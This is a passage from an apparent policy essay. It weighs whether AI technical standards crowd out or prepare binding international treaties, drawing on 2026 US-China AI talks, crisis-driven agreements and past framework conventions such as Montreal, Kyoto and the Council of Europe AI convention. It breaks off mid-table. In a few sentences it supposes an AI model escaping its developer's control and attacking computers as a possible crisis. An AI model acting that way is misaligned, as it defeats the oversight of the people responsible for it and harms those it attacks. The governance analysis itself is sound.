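FLI's more recent proposals include many measures that governments could take separately. Aguirre (2026), who heads FLI, says in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that AI companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. Aguirre wants every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies and their executives liable for serious harm, halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, and shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. Licensing would need a shared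 idea of what makes a system safe and controllable, so somebody would have to write a standard.

Brakel (2026), who directs FLI's policy work, calls in *We must pressure AI companies* for independent, binding oversight and for investment in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China. When company leaders proposed on-site inspectors and heads of state proposed an international institution, Brakel called these "excellent first steps" but warned governments not to shield companies from liability in return.

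In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026), the engineering professor Philippe Fauchet writes that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them", which describes a prisoner's dilemma. But Fauchet is sometimes closer to the incrementalists, wanting the leading companies to agree on limits and ways of checking them first, then take that agreement to governments.

These four writers say that voluntary measures are too weak, but none of them claims that technical standards displace treaties. Voluntary measures could be too weak even if they had no effect on the chances of a treaty.

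### Whether there was a treaty to displace

Incrementalists can reply that standards cannot displace a treaty that no major government was offering. Miotti concedes that there is "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation". At the UN in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as FLI noted when it published Aguirre's statement. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, but the government thought it the wrong approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Both countries had bills for a ban (Perrigo 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*), but bills without government support fall far short of an offer to other states.

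This reply limits how much harm standards can have done so far. If the chance of a treaty by some date would have been 2% without them, they can have lowered it by at most 2 percentage points. But the chance may not stay at 2%. Suppose there is a one in four chance of an accident that would raise it to 40% without a standard, but only to 20% with one already in place, because governments could tighten the standard instead. The standard then lowers the overall chance of a treaty by 5 percentage points (a quarter of 20), even though nobody is offering a treaty today.

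Critics who say that standards have already displaced binding rules would need to find a government that was moving towards a binding limit and abandoned it once a shared standard existed, even though its rivals and the danger had barely changed. Negotiating instructions might show that officials dropped a binding clause because the standard seemed sufficient, and staffing records might show who left the treaty team. A minister's speech citing ISO/IEC 42001 as a reason to wait would be weaker evidence, because a minister who already intended to refuse could cite the standard as an excuse.

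Critics could also compare governments that were about equally willing to accept limits before the standards work began, and check whether those that joined the work became less willing than those that stayed out. After a serious accident, they could check whether the governments with a shared standard proposed a treaty or only a new edition of the standard.

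## The case that binding rules depend on rival powers or a crisis

Standards can prepare for or displace a treaty only if they influence whether powerful states will sign one, and some people doubt that they do. On this third view, binding limits on frontier AI will come when the United States and China strike a bargain, or when a disaster forces governments to act. Negotiators could then write the technical text whether or not anyone had written a crosswalk between existing standards. Until then, standards committees can work for years without making a treaty more or less likely.

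### Why the leading powers hold back

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the politics and economics of AI make binding coordination nearly impossible at present. The United States has many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to limit them by treaty. China cannot accept verification that would let outsiders see confidential training processes or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Middle powers fear losing access to the technology, which makes them less inclined to support strict rules. A better definition of a frontier model would not remove any of these objections.

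Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, are more hopeful about a bargain. They argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. That can be true if a country that presses ahead alone also endangers itself, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

The earlier payoffs were 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for a race, 0 for holding back alone and 4 for pressing ahead alone. Suppose the last falls to 2 because a country that presses ahead might lose control of what it builds. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, restraint is worth 3*q* on average and pressing ahead is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1. Restraint is better only if *q* is above one half. Two countries that doubt each other could therefore stay in a race that neither wants.

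Governments may not see the danger this way. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult to "take aggressive action together".

Companies face the same rivalry. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back his company's work. Both acted outside the standards route and went further than a crosswalk does. But Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, and a company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again if they do.

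### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed AI several times in the autumn of 2026. Their teams raised it during trade consultations shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). US officials then announced plans for a line to report AI incidents. The summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

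According to statements the next day, the leaders had agreed that their countries would establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the "next round" in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes these steps as incremental and says the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

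An incident channel mostly solves a coordination problem. If an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese computers, both governments would gain from a quick warning that it was an accident. Neither would have to give up a capability to send that warning. The channel still depends on some trust, because a government may prefer to hide an embarrassing failure, and its rival may not believe the warning.

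In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington wanted the November talks to cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) that the United States would raise "superintelligence" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and hoped to exchange norms for testing large models. A week after the speech, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

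Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement does not show that officials also held the dialogue promised in September, and it is unclear whether they did.

Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how human control would work. A human is involved in the decision whether a commander examines each target or approves a list of a thousand in a minute. A rival would have to see inside the other side's command system to know which was happening, and no military is likely to allow that.

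The US position in November thus combined talks about AI risk with continued competition. Warnings, human oversight and shared testing norms would leave companies free to build more capable models. Trump had rejected international governance of AI at the UN in September and told reporters that month that "whoever wins with AI wins". Washington also introduced new restrictions on AI chips, which analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw as a test of the improved relationship.

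This sequence gives some support to the view that rival powers decide the pace. The incident channel came out of a leaders' summit and talks between trade officials, and improved relations between the two presidents seem to explain its timing better than any progress on standards. But model testing was on the American agenda for November, so shared tests may be part of the bargaining. The talks haven't produced a binding limit, so it remains unclear whether a bargain between rivals would produce one.

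### How a crisis could change the bargain

Wilkinson and colleagues think that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. Their examples include an AI failure that freezes financial markets, autonomous weapons that cross a "red line", and a model that its developer can't control. Such a shock concentrates attention and weakens the officials and companies that normally block agreement. It also gives governments a reason to let a few people decide quickly. The opportunity is brief, because attention moves on and those opponents regroup.

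They don't want a crisis, and they don't think that every crisis leads to good rules. From three detailed cases (the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic) they conclude that a shock is most likely to produce lasting governance when:

- nobody can deny what went wrong;
- it harms all the major powers about equally;
- it happens in a field where people already trust technical experts;
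- institutions for coordinating a response already exist.

They also cite the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. The four cases had very different results:

| Crisis | What existed beforehand | What followed internationally |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had non-binding guidelines on accidents | Binding conventions on nuclear accidents |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, the G20 and a forum of financial regulators | A stronger supervisory board and Basel III, a set of rules on banks' capital |
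| WannaCry, 2017 | No international body with jurisdiction | Clearer norms against attacking services such as hospitals |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | The World Health Organization (WHO), which had few means of enforcement | A Pandemic Agreement whose guidance on critical points is missing or non-binding |

The size of a disaster is a poor predictor of what states will sign afterwards. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but governments argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines, and made few lasting arrangements for the next emergency.

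The financial crisis is the paper's best example of a successful response, but it didn't produce a treaty that limits what banks may do. Basel III, which tightened an existing standard, has no legal force until national authorities put it into their own rules. People who fear crowding out could cite this case too, since governments responded to a serious shock by revising a standard instead of agreeing to a treaty. Still, banks that score above certain thresholds now automatically face closer supervision and must hold more capital. A similar response to an AI disaster might reduce the danger considerably without giving any state a binding security obligation.

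An AI crisis could also harm one country more than the other. If a Chinese model crippled American hospitals, the US government might suspect an attack and speed up its own military programme. Even an obvious accident could show both governments how powerful the technology was and make them more anxious to have it first. In the example above, a crisis that frightened both governments might lower the value of pressing ahead alone from 2 to 1, but one that demonstrated military power might raise it to 4 and bring back the prisoner's dilemma.

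Waiting for a crisis is also dangerous. Some of the disasters a treaty is meant to prevent would leave nobody able to negotiate one. Even a smaller disaster would do its harm before a treaty was agreed.

Two appeals in September 2026 favoured acting sooner. In one, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI are needed in response to technology executives' warnings. That would mean starting legal work before a disaster. Such work could include both technical standards and a treaty, so the argument does not settle which should come first.

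In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, say that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. They too want governments to act now, and their appeal is also compatible with either standards or a treaty coming first. But their two precedents are very different. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the response to COVID-19 as a warning, because governments had an international health body and still mostly acted alone.

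### Whether a prepared text changes what states sign

If crises open the way to treaties, the treaties could be drafted beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments can adopt quickly in an emergency. They propose settling the main duties, wording and general approach to compliance in advance, and putting the rest in modules so that governments can pick the parts that suit the crisis. They also recommend that existing bodies be ready to enforce the agreement.

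Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. A US-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to agree, so they could move relatively quickly once they were. But the draft amended the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty that already had institutions. It also set out the limit itself, which a crosswalk does not do. Governments agreed to Kigali without a sudden disaster, so it is better evidence for the value of preparation than for the claim that treaties need a crisis.

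A simple calculation shows how much a draft treaty might matter. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a major AI crisis over some period, after which governments stay willing to sign for 3, 6, 9 or 18 months, each equally likely. Without a draft, negotiators need 12 months, so they succeed only if governments stay willing for 18. The overall chance of a treaty is then a quarter of 30%, or 7.5%. With a draft, they need 4 months and succeed in three of the four cases, which raises the chance to 22.5%.

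That gain disappears if the time goes to settling disputes rather than drafting text. Suppose the United States and China need 12 months to settle whether foreign inspectors may examine their data centres, even with a good draft. The chance is then 7.5% with or without one. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that drafters can leave complex questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until governments approve the agreement and bring it into force. This makes a draft easier to produce in calm times, but governments must then do the hardest bargaining during the emergency.

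Chernobyl is the best of their cases for testing this. The IAEA had published non-binding guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had drawn on the guidelines to adopt binding conventions on both subjects. The guidelines had not led governments to accept binding duties before the accident, but afterwards they probably saved time and influenced what the duties were.

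But the conventions dealt only with warning other countries and helping after an accident. Neither limited the reactors a state could build. The closest equivalent in AI is the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026. If a crisis came while that agreement was the most developed text available, the quickest treaty to sign might be one that made the warnings compulsory. A limit on dangerous models would need a different draft, with a threshold and some way of checking compliance.

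A ready text can therefore affect what a treaty says as well as how quickly countries agree on it, sometimes for the worse. Ministers who must announce something within weeks may adopt whatever text already exists. If that is a management-system standard, the new duty would leave the models as dangerous as before. The text would also favor the countries that wrote it. Poorer countries had little say in the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, though it had hurt them too.

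### Where this view meets the incrementalist one

The crisis view and the incrementalist view are fairly easy to combine. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety institutes to build on their joint testing and take on formal roles in a crisis, and they recommend investment in evaluation infrastructure. Incrementalists would ask for much the same. Both sides could accept that standards rarely persuade a reluctant government to adopt binding rules, but help a government that already wants such rules to act before it changes its mind.

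They would still disagree about periods without a crisis. In the calculation above, the prepared text adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a treaty, all from the 30% of cases in which a crisis occurs. Incrementalists who rely on learning and trust expect standards work to have some effect in the other 70% too. The incrementalists' view would gain support if the United States and China signed a binding limit without a prior crisis, after years of shared testing had changed their view of each other.

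Trust can matter more in the bargaining version. If the two countries want mutual restraint but doubt each other, shared tests might raise *q* from 0.4 to 0.6, and both would then hold back. If each would rather press ahead even when sure that its rival will stop, reassurance won't lead either to hold back. So how much standards can do without a crisis depends partly on how dangerous each government believes its own models are.

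The strict version of the third view, that standards make no difference even after a shock, is harder to defend. Its supporters would have to show that governments facing similar crises signed equally strong agreements equally fast, whether or not a text had been prepared. Chernobyl and WannaCry differed in whether a text was ready, but they don't settle this because they also differed in how frightening they were and in whether an international body had authority to act.

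## What happened after framework conventions

Governments adopt a framework convention expecting to add specific duties later, usually in treaties called protocols. Incrementalists recommend a similar sequence for AI, and several decades of environmental and health treaties show how it has worked. A framework convention is a stronger start than a crosswalk, because it is already binding and its members have agreed that the problem needs a treaty. Crosswalks are therefore probably less likely to lead to limits, and might not do so even if framework conventions often do.

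### How long the specific duties took

The table counts from the day governments adopted each convention.

| Subject | Framework convention | Later treaty | In force | Years to adoption | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Vienna Convention, March 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | January 1989 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| European air pollution | Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, November 1979 | Sulphur protocol, July 1985 | September 1987 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
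| Climate | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), May 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, December 1997 | February 2005 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| Climate, second attempt | UNFCCC, May 1992 | Paris Agreement, December 2015 | November 2016 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| Biodiversity | Convention on Biological Diversity, May 1992 | Cartagena Protocol, January 2000 | September 2003 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| Tobacco | WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, May 2003 | Protocol on illicit trade, November 2012 | September 2018 | 9.5 | 15.3 |

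Leaving out Paris, the median wait was 5.6 years for a protocol and 11.3 years for one in force. These figures make the frameworks look more effective than they were, because some of the later treaties don't limit the harm that prompted the convention. The tobacco protocol requires governments to license manufacturers and track cigarette packs, which helps against smuggling but doesn't directly reduce smoking. (The tobacco convention was unusually specific from the start, requiring health warnings on at least 30% of each pack within three years.) The Cartagena Protocol regulates cross-border trade in living genetically modified organisms, so a country can comply with it while clearing its forests.

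The Paris Agreement requires each country to submit a climate plan every five years, but each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits, but only for industrialised countries. Only the ozone and air pollution frameworks led to limits that addressed the main problem and that governments repeatedly tightened.

### Why ozone moved fast

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone there. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Governments meeting in Vienna in 1985 still could not agree on an international limit. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted an aerosol ban like those they already had. The European Community preferred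 a cap on production capacity, which its producers would have met easily. So the governments signed a convention on research and cooperation, and a resolution calling for a protocol by 1987 if possible.

Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. When governments met in Montreal, researchers had not yet proved what caused this "hole", and the negotiators relied mainly on forecasts of gradual loss worldwide. But the hole made the danger much easier to picture, and a large international scientific assessment had given the delegations a common set of forecasts.

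A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers expected new rules at home, partly because an environmental group had sued the government, and they did not want to face those rules while European competitors escaped them. That September their industry association endorsed international limits. Incrementalists hope for this kind of lobbying from firms that have paid to meet an AI standard, but in the ozone case the threat of domestic law produced it.

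The US government also had an unusually good reason to sign. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2075, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Cutting CFCs unilaterally would still have brought it about $1.4 trillion. The United States therefore didn't face a prisoner's dilemma, because it stood to gain from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did.

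Other countries had weaker reasons to join, and the protocol changed their incentives through trade. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members a year after the protocol entered into force, and later restrictions covered products that contained them. Early members therefore made joining more attractive to everyone else. Suppose a country saves 3 by staying outside and continuing to use CFCs, but loses 10 multiplied by the share of the world market that has joined. If a tenth of the market has joined, the country saves 3 and loses 1, so it is better off outside. Once the share passes 30%, it is better off joining. The protocol could not enter into force until its members represented two-thirds of world consumption, and at that share the country would lose 6.7 by staying out. Developing countries also got a ten-year delay and, from 1990, a fund that paid for their conversion to substitutes.

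The first version of the protocol only required industrialised countries to halve their use of five CFCs by about 1999. But under its adjustment procedure, members could tighten the limits on any listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority represented at least half of the members' consumption. The new limit bound all members six months after notification, without another ratification. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC use in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They have never needed to vote, although the possibility of a vote weakens a lone objector's position.

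Adding new chemicals to the Montreal Protocol still requires a formal amendment, which each country must ratify. De Burca (2013) uses the protocol as an example of governance by continual revision and monitoring, which tends to suit problems whose causes are uncertain. Frontier AI is such a problem, but the protocol's members were revising a limit they had already accepted.

The Vienna Convention's contribution is hard to isolate. It gave the negotiators a forum and a target date after they had failed to agree, which probably saved time. But American regulators were preparing domestic limits anyway, and American companies wanted their competitors to face the same limits. Countries might well have agreed on a protocol around the same time without the convention.

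### Why climate did not

Climate negotiators copied the ozone sequence, and nearly every country soon joined the UNFCCC. The convention had a scientific panel, regular conferences and rules for reporting emissions, so it had much of what incrementalists expect to lead to deeper commitments.

The interests were different in the climate negotiations. Fossil fuels provided about four-fifths of the world's energy, and the companies and countries that sold them had no cheap substitute to offer. The benefits of cutting emissions would come decades later and go mostly to other countries. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that bound industrialised countries without also binding developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The protocol bound only industrialised countries. President Clinton's government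 signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

Kyoto's entry-into-force rule allowed Russia to block the protocol once the United States was outside it. The protocol needed ratifications from industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for about 17%, so the remaining countries could reach only about 47% without them. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the EU had agreed to terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

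Kyoto's members could do little about a breach. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could negotiate its own target for that period or refuse to take one. Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving. Kyoto had no trade measures against countries that stayed out, and no adjustment procedure that could bind a reluctant member. Its members adopted new limits for 2013 to 2020, but those limits needed ratification and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

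The Paris climate conference ended a long run of disappointments, including the Copenhagen Accord of 2009. Sabel and Victor describe Paris as the first major climate meeting in 18 years to end in success. Diplomats reached agreement by giving up on negotiated national limits. That may still have been better for the climate, because a stricter treaty that few large emitters joined could have achieved less.

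In the model used earlier, a government signs a treaty if its net benefit (*B*) exceeds the effort of writing one (*W*). The ozone and climate frameworks both lowered *W*. For the United States, *B* was large and positive for ozone, but American leaders thought it was negative for a binding climate limit. Two cases can't settle the matter, but the sequences were so similar that the sequence itself is unlikely to explain why the results differed.

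### Measurement before limits in Europe

European air pollution is better evidence for incrementalists. In the late 1960s, Scandinavian scientists blamed sulphur from other countries for the acid that was killing fish in their lakes, but British and West German officials doubted this. From 1972 the OECD ran a joint study in eleven countries, which found in 1977 that several received more sulphur from abroad than from domestic sources. The UN's economic commission for Europe then set up a permanent monitoring programme, EMEP, which included the Soviet bloc. EMEP came before the 1979 convention, whose members agreed in 1984 to finance it jointly, a year before they adopted any limit on emissions.

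EMEP combines national emissions figures, weather data and measurements from a network of stations to estimate how much of each country's pollution lands where. The result is a table with a row for each country that emits and a column for each country that receives. A simplified version for two countries might read:

| | Falls on A | Falls on B | Total emitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emitted by A | 60 | 40 | 100 |
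| Emitted by B | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total received | 70 | 80 | 150 |

Half of B's sulphur comes from A. Suppose B's soils can tolerate only 60, so its total must fall by 20. Four-fifths of B's emissions land at home, so B could do this alone by cutting 25 units. Only two-fifths of A's emissions reach B, so A would have to cut 50 units for the same effect. If a unit costs 3 to cut in B but only 1 in A, making the cuts in B costs 75 and making them in A costs 50. Without the table, neither government could know that the cheaper cut was in A or how much of the damage A's pollution caused, though the table doesn't determine who should pay.

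The first sulphur protocol hardly used this information. It required every member to cut either its emissions or the amount that crossed its borders to 30% below 1980 levels by 1993. Several governments had already planned cuts that large. The second protocol, in 1994, set a different limit for each country, based on EMEP's estimates and on maps of how much acid each area could absorb.

Measurement did less to change governments' positions. West Germany went from opposing limits to supporting them in 1982, after reports that its own forests were dying. Britain, whose pollution mostly fell elsewhere, stayed out of the 1985 protocol despite years of joint monitoring. It accepted limits in the 1994 protocol, when its electricity industry was already replacing coal with gas. European sulphur emissions have fallen by well over half since 1980, but the switch to gas and the collapse of heavy industry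 in the East account for part of the decline.

EMEP also had an advantage over AI testing because stations in Norway could detect sulphur from abroad without anybody's permission, whereas AI testers need a developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model. The Soviet Union could join EMEP without letting foreign inspectors into its power stations, and it agreed partly because it wanted a visible project of cooperation with the West.

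### Whether broad, shallow treaties deepen

Supporters of frameworks usually cite ozone and acid rain. In *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000), George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom looked for a wider pattern. Supporters of the transformational model recommend starting with as many states as possible, undemanding duties, decisions by consensus and little enforcement. Like the incrementalists, they expect shared information and joint work to lead to deeper duties.

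Downs, Danish and Barsoom compared environmental regimes that followed this design with others to see whether the first group had gone on to require more of its members. They found little support for the claim that starting with broad membership and shallow commitments leads to deeper commitments. Downs, David Rocke and Barsoom had already worked out an alternative in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). Under it, a few committed states start with a demanding agreement and admit others later, so the founders can set the terms before less willing states have a vote.

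Incrementalists can reasonably object to the comparison because governments mostly choose a soft start when they can't agree on anything stronger. Hard problems would therefore have both softer beginnings and shallower results, even if the soft beginning helped. The comparison also covered few regimes, and some needed more time. European governments, for example, adopted a protocol covering several air pollutants at once in 1999, two decades after their convention.

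Michael Gilligan challenged the argument about breadth in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). The trade-off arises if every member must accept the same duty, because each new reluctant member pulls the common level down. If duties can differ, a treaty can include reluctant states without weakening the other members' duties. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a ten-year delay, and the second sulphur protocol set national limits. Later statistical work on more than 200 global environmental treaties also found that monitoring and enforcement clauses did not deter countries from joining, although more specific duties did. A vague first treaty may win members, but on this evidence negotiators need not leave out monitoring to get them.

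*When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) is the broadest recent test, and it assembles a database of nearly 700 environmental agreements. It looks for goals that were specific and ambitious but not legally binding, such as the Paris aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A goal counted as having an effect only if it was followed by ways of measuring progress and by costly policy changes that governments would not otherwise have made. Of 73 groups of related treaties, eight contained such goals, and the goals could have influenced policy in only two of those eight, ozone and European acid rain.

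Even there, Benveniste and colleagues think the goals mostly encouraged governments that were already willing or nearly willing, and had little effect on the rest. They found that further progress depended on changes in domestic policy, new science, and outside inducements or pressure. This is evidence against the idea that declarations about AI safety will persuade reluctant governments. It is weaker evidence about framework conventions, because the study deliberately separated goals from negotiating forums and monitoring, which are the main things a framework convention adds.

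All of this research can overlook frameworks that failed. The table at the start of this section includes only conventions that were followed by a later treaty, so it shows how long the later treaty took but not how often one follows. Suppose governments try to write ten framework conventions. Four never enter into force, three enter into force but never get a binding protocol, and three get one. The success rate is 30%, but a researcher who studies only conventions in force will find 50%, and one who starts from well-known protocols will find 100%.

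Some attempts at a framework convention have produced no protocol, or no convention at all. The UN convention on desertification dates from 1994 and still has no protocol. Governments discussed a forest convention before the 1992 Rio summit but settled for a non-binding statement of principles, and no global forest convention has followed.

Governments adopted a stricter rule on Antarctic mining after rejecting a weaker one. In 1988 they agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining under controls. Australia and France refused to ratify it the following year, and in 1991 governments adopted a protocol to the Antarctic Treaty that banned mining. People who worry that weaker rules crowd out stricter ones can reasonably ask whether governments would have agreed to the ban if the 1988 convention had entered into force. But nobody was mining in Antarctica, so governments gave up much less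 by banning it than they would by limiting frontier AI.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

AI already has a framework convention. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in September 2024. The preamble recognises the convention's "framework character" and allows for further instruments on specific issues.

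The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI (2024) requires each party to have measures that protect human rights and democratic processes when public authorities use AI. Each party must have a system for identifying and reducing risks, require testing before first use "where appropriate", and give people a way to complain when an AI system significantly affects their rights. It must also report to the other parties within two years and name an independent body to oversee compliance. Parties are to settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means they choose.

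These duties are binding but leave each government a lot of discretion in how to meet them. The Council of Europe (2024) says in its explanatory report that the convention is not intended to create new human rights obligations, and that a party may fulfil its duties with measures it already has. For private companies, even voluntary measures can be enough. The EU will apply the convention's principles to companies through its AI Act, and Norway has also promised to apply them. Ukraine has said it will take other appropriate measures.

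One clause requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But the party decides which uses those are, and it may decide against a ban after the assessment. The clause resembles the line in the NIST crosswalk that calls for an organisation to determine whether development should proceed.

The exclusions matter more for frontier AI. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a dangerous model largely outside the convention, and an army could use one. The defence exclusion comes from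 the Council of Europe's founding statute. A protocol could add duties for civilian developers, but one that restricted military AI would go beyond what the organisation was set up to do.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl). China has not signed. The convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states, since the EU is not one. If all four came in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

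No protocol to the convention appears to be being prepared. The Council of Europe foresaw "additional binding or non-binding instruments" in its mandate for the committee that drafted the convention. That committee's successor looks after the convention until the parties can hold their own conference. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) gives the successor eleven tasks for 2026 and 2027, and none is to draft a protocol. Most concern HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, and one is a report on interoperability clauses. At the committee's first meeting, in April 2026, Moldova, Canada and Israel said they were working towards ratification. The agenda in the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) included five items on parts of the HUDERIA model but none on a protocol.

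This looks a bit like crowding out, since the officials responsible for a binding treaty are spending much of their time on guidance and compatibility. But the Council of Europe's meeting report mentions no government that wanted a protocol and settled for guidance. The committee's members also want the convention in force first, which is an ordinary reason to wait. They don't legally have to. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol a year before the Vienna Convention entered into force.

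Soft law did influence the convention, which is one of the signs that incrementalists should expect to see. The convention's drafters took their definition of an AI system from the OECD's revised definition of November 2023, partly to align terminology across countries. They also took account of the OECD's AI principles, a UNESCO recommendation and the G7's voluntary code for developers. Although the treaty is binding, it requires little of its members, and the borrowed definition covers AI in general, without any threshold for dangerous models.

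Amending the convention would be slow because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. If all 21 signatories joined and each had a 95% chance of accepting a given amendment, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.95²¹, or about 34%. A separate protocol could avoid this problem by binding only the states that joined it, but the states that most needed restraining could stay out.

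Two earlier Council of Europe treaties had very different results. The framework convention on national minorities has been in force since 1998 and has no protocol. But in January 1998, only nine months after the convention on human rights and biomedicine opened for signature, it gained a protocol banning the cloning of human beings, which entered into force in 2001. The birth of Dolly the sheep, announced in February 1997, had alarmed governments, and hardly any of them wanted to clone people. A protocol on frontier AI, however, would have to restrain a technology that its most important members very much want to build.

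### Treaty delays and the pace of AI

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this "time horizon" is doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are mostly software, and that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

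At that rate, the time horizon would double more than eight times in 2.5 years, the gap between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. It would grow about 320-fold, from 27 hours to roughly 8,700 hours, which is more than four years of full-time work. Over the median wait of 5.6 years, it would grow more than 400,000-fold, a figure too large to be very informative. The trend could slow, and longer tasks are not the same as greater danger. Still, if negotiators chose a threshold or test at the start of even the fastest sequence in the table, it would apply to very different models by the end.

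Forecasts of particular milestones raise a similar problem. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The next table adds the earlier delays to two adoption dates, May 2024 for the Council of Europe convention and December 2026 for a hypothetical new framework.

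| Pace | From May 2024: protocol adopted | In force | From December 2026: protocol adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
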